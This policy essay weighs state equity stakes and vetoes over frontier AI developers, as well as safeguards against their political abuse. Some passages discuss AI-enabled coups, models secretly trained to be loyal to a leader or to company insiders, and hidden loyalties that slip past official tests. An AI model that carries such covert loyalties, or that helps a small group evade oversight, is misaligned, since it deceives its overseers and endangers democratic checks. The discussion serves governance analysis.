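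The Financial Times revealed OpenAI's proposal on 2 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, Altman had suggested that every leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. The government would have paid no cash. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress.

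The report appeared six days after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 and six days before the administration approved a wider launch. The discussions had been going on for more than a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), so the delay did not prompt them, although the timing could suggest that the company was offering shares in return for consent. Nobody outside the talks can know whether the offer made officials more accommodating in July.

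Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wants the government to have much more control. On 18 June he introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies would pay a tax in stock instead of cash. The bill also covers chipmakers and would pay every American an annual sum, according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). Newsday reported that a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could use them to block decisions that hurt Americans.

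Half the votes would give the commission a stronger veto than Lower Saxony's 20%. An ordinary shareholder resolution needs more than half of the votes cast, so the commission could block one by voting against it, but could not pass anything alone. This assumes one vote per share. Founders of some technology companies hold shares with extra votes, so half the stock of such a company could carry far fewer than half the votes.

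Shareholders do not usually vote on whether to release a model, so the board seats would matter more. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes Sanders's plan for "equal representation on each company's board". Public directors who voted together could deadlock a board over a release, unless the chair had a tie-breaking vote, as at large German companies.

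Tech Times reported in June that Anthropic was staying out of the talks about stakes, although Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) counts it among the companies that have suggested milder ways to share AI's profits. Despite its dispute with Lutnick, Anthropic argued even after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but by a better process, according to Transformer.

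### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would have "a vested interest" in deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release if it owned 5% of the company. If delaying a dangerous model reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, or about $85 billion, the public fund holding the stake would lose about $4.3 billion.

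As in the earlier example of the plant, bearing part of the cost of a refusal would discourage officials from refusing for frivolous or electoral reasons. But the loss would be the same if the model were dangerous, so a stake would also discourage the refusals that the veto is meant to allow.

The government might also favour one company over another. If its fund owned 5% of OpenAI and nothing else, and a restriction on Anthropic moved $10 billion in value from Anthropic to OpenAI, the fund would gain $500 million. If the fund owned 5% of both, the gain and the loss would cancel out. If every leading developer contributed the same percentage, as Altman has suggested, the government would therefore have no financial reason to favour one of them, but it would still have a reason to favour all of them over people their models might harm, or over a new competitor in which the fund owned nothing.

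A few billion dollars is little to a government that spends about $7 trillion a year, and the officials who review models would receive none of it. Payments to voters could matter more. OpenAI's $42.6 billion is about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, so a fund that paid out 4% a year would send each person $5 a year. At the same rate, the $7 trillion that Sanders expects his fund to hold would pay each person more than $800 a year. A president who restricted a major release shortly before an election would then risk cutting a payment that almost every voter received.

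## Would a state veto over AI developers limit or concentrate power?

US officials justified their restrictions on AI models in 2026 by pointing to hackers and foreign armies. A veto over frontier AI developers could also be meant to keep the people who run those companies from becoming too powerful, but it could make whoever holds the veto too powerful instead.

Power concentration here means one person or a small group gaining control that elections, courts, legislatures or rivals can no longer check. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts coups, democratic backsliding and the corporate capture of governing bodies as forms of it, so either a government or a company could be responsible.

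### How AI could help a small group seize power

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep the country running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could do much of their work instead. They worried about AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

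Open loyalty is the simplest of these. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of military systems that developers train to obey a head of state rather than the law. Whoever commands them could use them for a coup.

A model with a secret loyalty behaves normally but quietly furthers one person's interests. If it helps build later models, they may have the same loyalty, and governments may use them in their armies. Hadshar thinks outsiders would struggle to detect such loyalties if one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's.

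Exclusive access matters because the best models could plan propaganda, find weak points in a constitution or break into other people's computers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the coup report's extreme case, in which one person could have "access to millions of superintelligent AI systems, all helping them seize power". Exclusive access can arise without anyone initially intending to seize power. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic created it, seemingly with good intentions, when it gave its Mythos model only to a small group of organisations.

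No government has fallen to an AI-enabled coup. Hadshar admits that some of the scenarios may sound far-fetched, and notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. But one reason is that coups need many willing people, and AI could reduce the number needed.

### The case for a veto

The argument for letting the state block an AI developer's decisions rests on three premises:

1. Advanced AI may give a company's leaders power that markets and boards cannot check.
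2. A state can check it.
3. A right only to block is less dangerous than ownership.

The AI market is concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a 2025 figure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government invested $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He thinks a company that achieved superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) could launch cyberattacks or design new weapons to seize power.

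However, Chinese and open-source developers lag the leading companies by only a few months, according to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Whether a lead of a few months is dangerous depends on how AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth is super-exponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path.

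A simple formula for such a path is

$$y = \frac{1}{m},$$

where $y$ is a developer's capability and $m$ is the number of months left before the curve would shoot up to infinity. No real curve does that, but the formula is good enough to show the effect. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. When B has 24 months left, A has 18 and is a third more capable. When B has 12 months left, A has six and is twice as capable. If both companies instead doubled their capability every six months, A would always be exactly twice as capable and would never pull further away.

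The growth may also be unremarkable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possible outcome of AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt easily. Competition would then limit developers' power without a veto. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

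An AI company's board seems to be a weaker check on it than its competitors are. OpenAI and Anthropic both have governance structures that in theory put their mission before profit, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that anyone believes the companies work that way.

A state could plausibly do better because it can enforce a refusal, and voters can replace the people in charge. But Segal points out that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined rules that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers and found that the measurement methods, thresholds and institutions for assessing models mostly did not exist yet. An official who relies solely on a developer to learn what its model can do will find it hard to know when to refuse.

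The premise about blocking is that a veto holder can only stop what a company wants to do, whereas an owner can order it to train a model for propaganda. If the state refuses a release, the older models stay on the market and only the developer is worse off than before.

But waiting is expensive for the developer because, as Schneier and Sanders note, frontier models lose their value within months. If a new model would earn $6 billion, spread evenly over the 12 months until another replaces it, each month without an answer would cost $500 million. A steel company might have to buy consent with an expensive, visible investment. An AI developer could instead change how its model describes the president, which would cost almost nothing and which few people would notice. A government can therefore use a veto to extract concessions more easily from an AI developer than from a steel company.

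### The case against a veto

A president could make his consent conditional on any of the things the coup report warns about. He could ask for a version of the model that follows his orders without the usual refusals, for several months' use before anyone else has it, or for changes in what it tells the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar foresaw that government officials, as well as chief executives, might demand exclusive access on security grounds. The demand would look reasonable because a genuine safety review also requires early access.

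Opponents also point out that a head of state already commands soldiers, police and spies, while company leaders who want to rule a country have to obtain an army or get past one. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats governments as a special problem for this reason, and ranks their misuse of AI as about as important as the risk that AI will pursue goals of its own. An AI that follows orders exactly does not protect against a coup by the person giving them.

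At present even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders after the president declared martial law, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. AI systems that replaced those commanders might not refuse. Leaders also have to work through a large bureaucracy, which slows them down, and AI could remove that delay.

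The same change weakens the checks inside companies, because a developer that replaces its engineers with AI has fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist. Forethought accepts this but still considers the state more worrying because of its size and its monopoly on legitimate force.

A private company can be a check on the state. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes as, from the military's point of view, a vendor's "categorical veto". A developer that needs the same government's consent for its next release will find it harder to refuse. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide these things, and Forethought doubts that companies can police governments well, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep data on how officials use their models. But it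 would be odd to remove one of the few existing obstacles to domestic surveillance in order to prevent concentrated power.

Supporters of a veto can reply that officials already have most of this leverage through export controls, contracts and informal requests. A formal veto limited to a list of decisions might add some useful rules and little new power. That is a good reply if the formal veto replaces the informal pressure. But China's state shares in internet companies added to the censors' existing powers, and an American veto could easily add to the informal pressure in the same way.

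### Nationalization, public shares and private control

Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) want the state to go much further than a veto. If stock market investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic are not worth the money, the two want the US to nationalize both companies. National laboratories would then develop the models under the oversight of Congress, and regulated utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply electricity or water.

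Supporters of public AI laboratories argue that these laboratories could cooperate instead of duplicating each other's expensive training runs, refuse advertising, and train only on properly licensed data. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, and the US has a long record of public research in spaceflight and nuclear power.

Their plan does not protect against a government that wants to misuse the laboratories. Congress controls budgets and can hold hearings, but American national laboratories normally belong to departments that answer to the president. He could order a laboratory to build a model loyal to him, whereas if the state held only a veto, he would at least have to bargain for one. The state would also step in at the wrong time to prevent concentrated power, because it would take over only companies that investors had given up on. A company that was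 rapidly becoming richer than its rivals would stay private.

Fewer competing training runs would save money but might leave fewer independent developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralizing development would probably do more harm than good because it risks concentrating power.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, prefer public shares that carry votes and board seats. They observe that voters do not elect OpenAI's board and have no say in whether a model is designed more to keep people engaged than to tell them the truth. A public director could raise such questions inside the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already uses its shares to limit executive pay, and France's fund votes for more disclosure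 about climate risks.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Take Equity Stakes for Public Purposes* warns that a MAGA government might "push boards to help the president's family enrich itself", and it calls for Congress to supervise how officials vote the shares. But it also praises public equity for its speed, citing Granite City, and much of that speed came from leaving Congress out. The paper itself criticizes recent deals for bypassing Congress entirely. Having Congress review every important vote would slow the government down, but without that review the president would in practice decide.

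Norway's fund is also a poor guide to what a large stake would do, because it spreads its money over more than 7,000 companies and so has limited influence on any one of them. Wilkins and Tucker want public directors to be able to cancel an order to produce misleading content, and staff who disobey to be dismissed. Directors with that power could also cancel an order to keep the model politically neutral.

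Adam Thierer rejects all of these ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects state control to slow innovation, reward companies with political connections and weaken America against its competitors. His argument about speech is the most relevant to political abuse. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and talk-show hosts' remarks about Trump. Thierer expects officials with similar power over AI developers to use it to influence what models say. He prefers many competing models, with broad taxes and general rules to deal with any harm.

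A later R Street Institute essay describes how a blocking vote can increase the blocker's own power. In 2015 Renault's board proposed keeping one vote per share. A French law would otherwise have doubled the votes of long-term shareholders such as the state. The government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, which let it block the proposal and get the extra votes. The essay calls this the golden share trap, although France held ordinary shares.

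Thierer's case depends on lasting competition. If one developer pulled far ahead, its rivals could no longer restrain it, and a tax or a general rule might take effect too late. His example of the broadcasters also counts against part of his proposal, because Carr had no shares in those companies and threatened them through an ordinary licensing system. General rules therefore need limits on officials' discretion as much as state shareholdings do.

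### Company insiders seize control of a model

Suppose a chief executive and four engineers secretly train a model to be loyal to them. The company is about to sell it to the army and several power companies. The government can veto releases and sales.

If officials discovered the model's hidden loyalty, they could block every sale. But the insiders would keep their plot secret and submit what looked like a normal model, and the officials' tests might not detect the loyalty.

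A veto over releases does not restrict use inside the company, and it can make access more exclusive. If officials block a release because a model is too capable, the company's leaders still have the model while everyone else does not. To restrict insiders, the veto would also have to cover training and internal use, and the government would need people or monitoring inside the company to enforce it.

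Even then, the insiders could mislead the person who decides. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, a US company called Apex gets three of the nine seats on a government oversight council and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. Apex plans to merge with a rival, which would give the new company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The government has the power to block the merger, and the president proposes to do so. The proposal is dropped after the council's economic models, using evidence supplied by Apex, predict that blocking the merger would cause a collapse.

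A veto is most useful against steps that insiders cannot complete alone, such as a merger, a sale to the army, or a change in the company's articles that stops the board from dismissing the chief executive. If the state refused any of these, directors, courts and worried employees would have time to act.

If the insiders already control the model, a veto will not remove them. The state would have to go beyond a veto and order the company to open its records, retrain the model or hand over its weights. This might be justified in an emergency, but officials who take the weights then have the same power that the insiders wanted. Someone else has to be able to take it away from them.

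### A president wants a loyal model

In another case, a president tells a developer that its next model should defend his record and should not help his opponents prepare lawsuits. The developer refuses. The president holds a veto over new releases, with no deadline for using it.

A president who dislikes a new AI model could use a veto to keep it off the market, but he could not build one that is loyal to him. The older model, which he also dislikes, would remain available. A rich developer might wait for the next president, and in the meantime people could use models from any company the veto did not cover.

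The president can use the veto to command a developer that would lose too much by waiting. If the veto covers all the leading developers, the president can approve whichever one gives in first, and that company will take customers from the others each month they hold out. Competition, which Thierer relies on to protect users from political control, would then reward loyalty to the president. The president might not need to give instructions, because developers could work out what he wanted from the models he approved.

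A leader may not need a veto to control the government's own AI systems, because he can commission a loyal model for the police or the army. But developers might refuse the contract, employees might leak it, and officers might disobey. The veto gives him a way to pressure the developers.

A veto could limit a president's power if it covered sales to the government and belonged to a body he could not dismiss. That body could stop the army from adopting a model that obeyed him personally. It would need access to classified contracts to do so, and a president would probably resist granting it.

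### A safety refusal just before an election

Suppose that in October of an election year, testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks. The official in charge blocks its release until December. One of the developer's owners is a large donor to the opposition.

A refusal's timing just before an election is, by itself, weak evidence of a political motive. If five developers each released four major models a year, more than three releases would normally fall in the 60 days before any election, and even an honest official would refuse some of the releases in that period. Steel plants close much less often, so a refusal to allow a closure just before a vote stands out more.

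Frequent releases also make it easier to compare the refusal with how the official treated similar models from developers friendly to the government, if outsiders can see the test results.

A pure block works well here if it applies to everyone, because hospitals are safer and voters can still use last month's models. But if the government can share the model with chosen partners, the governing party might get it before the vote and its opponents might not, which is the risk Conner raised about the American framework. To prevent this, the block would have to apply to the government too, except for testing.

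An official with a veto starts to command the developer when he offers to approve its model in October if the developer changes what the model says about the election. Some changes would be sensible, such as directing voters to the official list of polling stations. Others could stop the model from discussing a scandal about a minister. The developer might describe both kinds of change as safety improvements.

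An official could also abuse the power by giving consent. If voters were eager for the new model, the official might approve it in October despite the danger to hospitals.

### Who holds the veto and how many developers it covers

On power concentration alone, the disagreement comes down to four quantities. Over ten years, say, let

- $p_c$ be the chance that a company's leaders would seize power with AI if the state had no veto
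- $v$ be the fraction of those seizures that a veto would stop
- $p_s$ be the chance that a head of state tries to escape the limits on his power with the help of AI
- $d$ be the amount that the veto adds to his chance of success.

If the risks are small enough to add together, the veto makes power concentration less likely when

$$p_c v > p_s d.$$

In an invented example, $p_c$ is 2% and $p_s$ is 4%. A veto that would stop a quarter of seizures by insiders prevents 0.5 percentage points of risk. If it also raises the president's chance of success from 30% to 40%, it adds 0.4 points, so it is barely worth having. A veto that covers only releases and stops just 5% of seizures by insiders prevents 0.1 points while still adding 0.4, so it does more harm than good. If someone outside the president's control holds the veto and it raises his chance of success by only two points, it adds 0.08 points,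 and even the veto over releases is slightly better than none.

Nobody knows the real values. The comparison also leaves out the ordinary safety benefits of a veto, such as keeping a dangerous model from criminals. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* lists fewer opportunities for misuse among the main advantages of government control, but also notes the danger of putting too much power in the wrong hands.

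The number of developers covered affects both sides of the inequality. Covering more of them gives the state a better chance of stopping insiders, whichever developer they work for, but it also leaves fewer models outside a president's control.

| | Veto covers one developer | Veto covers all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| **President decides** | He can hold back one company and help its rivals, but people can use the rivals' models | He can make every developer compete for his approval |
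| **Someone he cannot dismiss decides** | The veto restrains one company's leaders and leaves the others free | Insiders have the fewest ways round it, but every developer has a reason to capture the decision-maker |

Officials with a veto over one developer can also decide which company leads, even if they can only block development. In the earlier example of super-exponential growth, company A had six months left on its curve when B had 12, so A was twice as capable. If officials then halted A's development for nine months, A would still have six months left, but B would have only three and would be twice as capable as A.

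If there were only one developer, a veto over it would cover all advanced AI in the country. Strict approval rules could push the industry toward a single developer, because large companies can survive long delays that small ones cannot. But an American veto would not reach Chinese developers or models that people have already downloaded. The Cairo Review warns that more American control makes these alternatives more attractive. They limit both what a president could do to public debate with a veto and how far he could protect anyone from a dangerous model.

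Supporters of a veto are right if one developer is pulling ahead of its rivals, officials can see what its leaders do with the model internally, and the decision-maker is independent of the head of state. Opponents are right if several developers remain close in model performance, the president or someone he can dismiss decides, and the government is replacing soldiers and officials with AI that nobody else can inspect. In late 2026, the US was closer to the opponents' first two conditions, since the best models performed similarly and the officials who restricted them answered to the president.

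Neither side addresses what happens when a president and a developer want the same thing. The president could approve a loyal model and protect the developer from its rivals in return for help staying in office. He would then have no reason to use the veto, and the developer would have no reason to go to court. Only someone outside the deal could stop them, such as a legislature that could see the contract, an engineer who reported it or an officer who refused to use the model.

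## Safeguards against political abuse of a state veto

Safeguards are meant to give people outside a bargain between a president and an AI developer the information or the power they need to stop it. Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets a minister block takeovers or attach conditions to them. It combines several safeguards, and almost five years of use give some idea of how they work.

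### The British law on takeovers

The Act covers purchases of companies and of assets such as source code, whatever the buyer's nationality. It doesn't cover how existing owners run a company, so a minister could not use it to stop a plant closure or the release of an AI model. In practice the decisions belong to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a cabinet post that Louise Haigh took over in July 2026, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The minister has to follow a fixed procedure:

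1. The minister publishes a statement of how she expects to choose deals for full review, which the Act calls "calling in". Either house of Parliament can reject the statement within 40 days.
2. She may call in a deal if she reasonably suspects a risk to national security. If the deal is already complete, she normally has six months from learning of it, and at most five years from completion.
3. She has 30 working days to assess the deal, and can add 45 if she reasonably believes there is a risk. Any further time needs the buyer's agreement.
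4. She must then clear the deal or make a final order. An order requires her to find that a risk is more likely than not, and to reasonably consider its terms necessary and proportionate.
5. The order must state her reasons, and she must publish a summary of them. She may leave out anything that would harm commercial interests or national security.
6. A challenger normally has 28 days to go to court.

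In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications, called in 60 deals and made nine final orders, only one of which prohibited a purchase. Officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a notification, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* estimates that complex deals took about 110 working days from filing to decision.

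The annual report behind these figures helps outsiders look for bias. Chinese investors accounted for 2% of notifications but 30% of call-ins, as White & Case notes, which fits a concern with security. But outsiders cannot tell from a breakdown by sector and nationality whether ministers treat a deal differently when it affects jobs in a marginal constituency. This matters because the typical conditions listed in *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021* (Scott, 2026) include a promise to "retain certain existing operational activity in the UK", which could protect either a secure laboratory or a factory in a marginal constituency.

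### The holder, the grounds and the deadline

If a veto belongs to an office rather than a named person, each new office-holder inherits the files and can find out what the last one promised. US Steel's charter names Trump, which breaks that continuity. Giving the veto to an office is weak protection by itself, because a president can tell the office-holder what to sign. A rule could require whoever signs a decision to declare in writing whether anyone else asked for it. To hide an instruction, the signer would then have to make a false statement, which a career official might refuse to do.

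A narrow list of grounds limits what the office-holder can claim to be protecting. The British Act allows only one ground, national security, but doesn't define it, and politicians have been broadening its meaning. Scott quotes the prime minister's argument that "economic security is national security", and a government claim that economic security depends on raising living standards in every part of the country. If both are true, protecting wages in a marginal constituency is a matter of national security. A tighter law would name the harms that justify a refusal and expressly exclude employment as a ground. Officials might then have no ground for refusing something dangerous that nobody had foreseen, so the law might also need a temporary emergency ground.

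A deadline with consent by default, like the Belgian one, stops an official from winning a concession by keeping a company waiting. The British Act protects companies less. It requires the minister to decide in time, and a buyer can ask a court to review a failure to act, but a deal is not automatically approved if the minister misses the deadline.

Officials can also extend the British deadline by formally requesting information, because the days until they receive an answer don't count towards the time limit. If the minister used the full 75 working days and sent three requests that each took ten working days to answer, the assessment would last 105 working days. Paul, Weiss reports that the government is using such requests more often. This may be because it has more complicated deals to review, but a law could still cap the total length of the pauses.

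Consent by default also allows an official to do a company a quiet favour by letting the deadline pass without signing anything. To make this harder, the law could require the government to publish every case in which the deadline passed without a decision and name the official responsible.

### Published reasons

A British case shows that a duty to give reasons may offer little protection. In late 2024 a final order required a company backed by Chinese state funds to sell its stake in Future Technology Devices International, which develops USB chips. The judge, Mr Justice Butcher, called the relevant paragraphs of the order "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive". Scott explains that he upheld the order anyway because internal documents showed that the minister had considered the reasons properly, and because the Act did not make an order invalid for lacking reasons.

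The buyer got an explanation from the internal documents, but readers of the published notice learned almost nothing. A stricter law could make a refusal lapse unless the minister published adequate reasons within a few days. It should also require reasons for consents, since a rule covering only refusals would miss a minister who sells a consent. The American framework for AI models is much further from this standard because, as Conner complained, the framework itself is secret.

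### Threats that never become decisions

The more companies expect the state to use its veto, the less often it has to. A year without refusals may therefore mean that officials left companies alone or that every company gave in.

Published records usually don't show whether a deal raised no serious problem or the buyer abandoned it after a warning from an official. The British government need not publish anything about an individual deal before it makes a final order, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). Last year, 51 of the 60 deals it called in did not lead to an order. Most of them probably raised no serious problem, but the 51 would also include any that buyers abandoned after such a warning.

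A public log could record such warnings. Any official who discussed a covered decision with a company would log the date, who took part and what each side asked for. The company would file its own note with an inspector. If a conversation appeared in only one set of notes, the inspector would know that someone had left it out. American agencies already have a narrower rule, which requires officials in formal hearings to put improper private contacts on the public record.

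The log has three weaknesses. Neither side will record a bargain that suits them both, so it will stay hidden unless an employee reports it. Officials can also speak through a donor or a party colleague, and a company can guess what a president wants and act on it without any conversation to record. Inspectors would have some chance of catching such guesses if companies had to report every covered plan that they dropped or changed shortly before they were due to announce it, though executives could disagree in good faith about what counted as a plan.

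Officials could also be required to put any demand on the company in writing within, say, three days or withdraw it. Under that rule, a call like Lutnick's to US Steel would have produced either an order or an admission that there was none. The rule would work better as an automatic duty, which the company could not waive in return for a favour, than as a right the company had to invoke. US Steel and OpenAI both had reasons to stay on good terms with the administration, and a company in that position may never use such a right.

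Threats can also come from other parts of the government. An official might threaten to cancel a defence contract to get a promise about a model's release. A log limited to the veto would not record that threat. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, which opposes federal stakes in AI companies, urges Congress to clarify the limits on agencies' powers so that they cannot use procurement, export controls or informal pressure to favour some companies over others. A log of contacts would make such limits easier to enforce if it covered every agency that buys from or regulates the company.

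American courts can sometimes act directly against a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress speech they dislike. A developer might use that ruling if an official threatened to hold back a model because of what it told users about the president. The ruling would be little help if the official demanded that the developer build a new data centre in a swing state.

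### Courts that can see secret evidence

In *Ralls*, American judges gave the company a right to see only the unclassified evidence, and nobody outside the government could test the rest. British courts have a procedure for testing secret evidence under a 2013 law, which lets the judge see material that the challenger and its lawyers cannot. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the challenger's interests in the closed hearing, but they generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the challenger.

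The High Court judge in *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024) used this procedure. LetterOne, an investment company with Russian owners, had to sell the British broadband provider Upp after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The judge ruled against LetterOne on the open evidence and added in a secret judgment that the closed evidence supported her conclusion, according to the Court of Appeal in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*.

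Judges may be reluctant to disagree with a minister even when they can see all the evidence. Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Rules No Right to Fair Value Compensation* counts three judgments under the Act, all of which showed significant deference to the government. That could mean the ministers had good cases. Both final orders that reached judgment concerned owners with links to Russia or China, so no court has yet considered a refusal that seemed to be made for electoral reasons.

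LetterOne also lost its claim for compensation in the Court of Appeal in November 2025. It had sold Upp for far less than it had invested, according to the UK Supreme Court (2026), which has agreed to hear a further appeal. The outcome could affect the incentives for abuse, because if the state had to compensate owners, a politician would have to find public money for an unnecessary refusal, as he does when he overstaffs a state company. Scott notes that nobody in the case thought compensation would harm national security. However, a minister short of money might then approve a dangerous deal.

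Review also depends on who may sue. A company that gave the government something in return for its consent will not challenge that consent, so the law would have to let workers, customers or rivals sue. Rivals would sometimes do so just to cause delay.

### Two signatures and notice to the legislature

A law can require a second body to agree before a refusal takes effect. Suppose the minister and the second body would each support 90% of justified refusals and 30% of abusive ones, and decide independently. Together they would approve 81% of the justified refusals and only 9% of the abusive ones. If the second body copies the minister, as it may well do when a president appoints and can dismiss both, the figures stay at 90% and 30%.

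The law should require both bodies to agree before the state can veto a company's action. If the company instead needed approval from both, each body would have its own veto, and the company might have to satisfy two sets of demands.

Telling the legislature is a weaker check, but it reaches people who may want to expose abuse. The government could send a confidential notice of each refusal, consent and logged threat to a committee that includes opposition members. The value of these notices depends heavily on who controls the committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and that Senator Ed Markey joked about the number of subpoenas they would print. A committee run by the president's party might ignore the same notices. Giving minority members the right to demand answers would make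 the safeguard less dependent on elections, although members who receive secrets usually cannot repeat them in public.

Parliament's power to reject a minister's statement would not transfer to the United States. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. The British power is also modest, because the statement does not legally limit which deals the minister may call in.

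### Conflicts of interest and expiry dates

Conflict-of-interest rules mainly guard against capture and personal gain. The decision-maker would have to declare and sell any investment in the company or its rivals, stay out of cases involving former employers, and wait some years before working for a company whose request he had decided. The rules would also have to cover relatives' businesses to address the doubts about TikTok's investors. The main federal criminal law on conflicts of interest exempts the president, so an American veto would need its own rule. Even a strict rule would not stop a politician who only wants votes, because electoral advantage is not a financial interest.

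If a veto has an expiry date, the government must justify it again to keep it, by which time the original danger may have passed. Klaassen criticises Washington's corporate stakes for having no exit strategy, and the same criticism applies to the permanent share in US Steel, though some of its vetoes expire. A legislature could, for example, review the veto every three years and examine the log before renewing it. Officials can evade this safeguard by requiring a company to accept an extension in return for some other approval, and a company that can wait can postpone a closure or sale until the veto lapses.

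### The cases compared

The last column of this table is a judgement about events that did not happen, so it is less certain than the rest.

| Case | Decision-maker | Stated ground | What was sought | What limited it | Safeguard most likely to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vivo sale, 2010** | Sócrates's government | National interest | A Portuguese business in Brazil | An imminent European judgment | Narrow grounds |
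| **Hungarian quarry** | Innovation and technology minister | Building supplies | No foreign owner | Court review | Court review, already available |
| **Nippon Steel's purchase, January 2025** | Biden | Domestic steel capacity | American ownership | Very little; his successor reversed it | Agreement of CFIUS |
| **Granite City, 2025** | Trump or Lutnick | No published reasons | Continued work at the plant | The charter's list of subjects | Narrow grounds, if no defence steel was at risk |
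| **TikTok, 2025** | Trump | Time for a sale | A sale he approved | A legal deadline he did not enforce | A right for outsiders to sue |
| **Volkswagen, 2026** | Lies, with employee representatives | None required | No closures or separate divisions | The threat of a shareholder vote | Probably none |
| **ByteDance's Beijing unit** | Wu Shugang, presumably for the CAC | "Correct" public opinion | Editorial control | Very little | None without independent courts |
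| **Fable 5, June 2026** | Lutnick | Foreign military use | Security promises | A narrow route to court | A short deadline and a second signature |
| **GPT-5.6, June 2026** | Not disclosed | None published | A limited release | OpenAI's legal right to refuse | An automatic written decision |

Biden's block is the clearest case for requiring a second signature, because the committee had told him that it could not agree. At Volkswagen, the employees could have defeated the July plan without the state, so restraining Lies would have changed little. A log would probably have done more to inform people about Granite City and GPT-5.6 than to change what happened in either case. It would still have been useful, because voters and judges could have examined the demands while they mattered.

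### Can an American holder be independent of the president?

Several of these safeguards need someone whom the president cannot dismiss at will. Congress used to provide for this by setting up commissions whose members the president could remove only for causes such as neglect or misconduct. Trump dismissed one such member, Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the commission's members. The decision overruled a precedent from 1935.

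Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use it must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the Court's view, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out "a congressional mandate against private parties". A federal commission that stopped a company from releasing an AI model would be carrying out such a mandate.

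The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection from dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by the head of an agency. Congress might therefore try giving the veto to one of them, though an official with the final say over the country's most powerful technology would be hard to describe as lower-ranking.

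The Court's decision covered only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. Congress can still require a quorum, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. On a five-member commission split three to two, a four-vote rule would prevent the president's party from refusing a release on its own.

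A president could respond by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. If the commission then lacked a quorum, every model would go ahead under consent by default, while under prior approval none could until the president chose new members and the Senate confirmed them. The Senate could reject the president's nominees, but the commission would still be unable to act.

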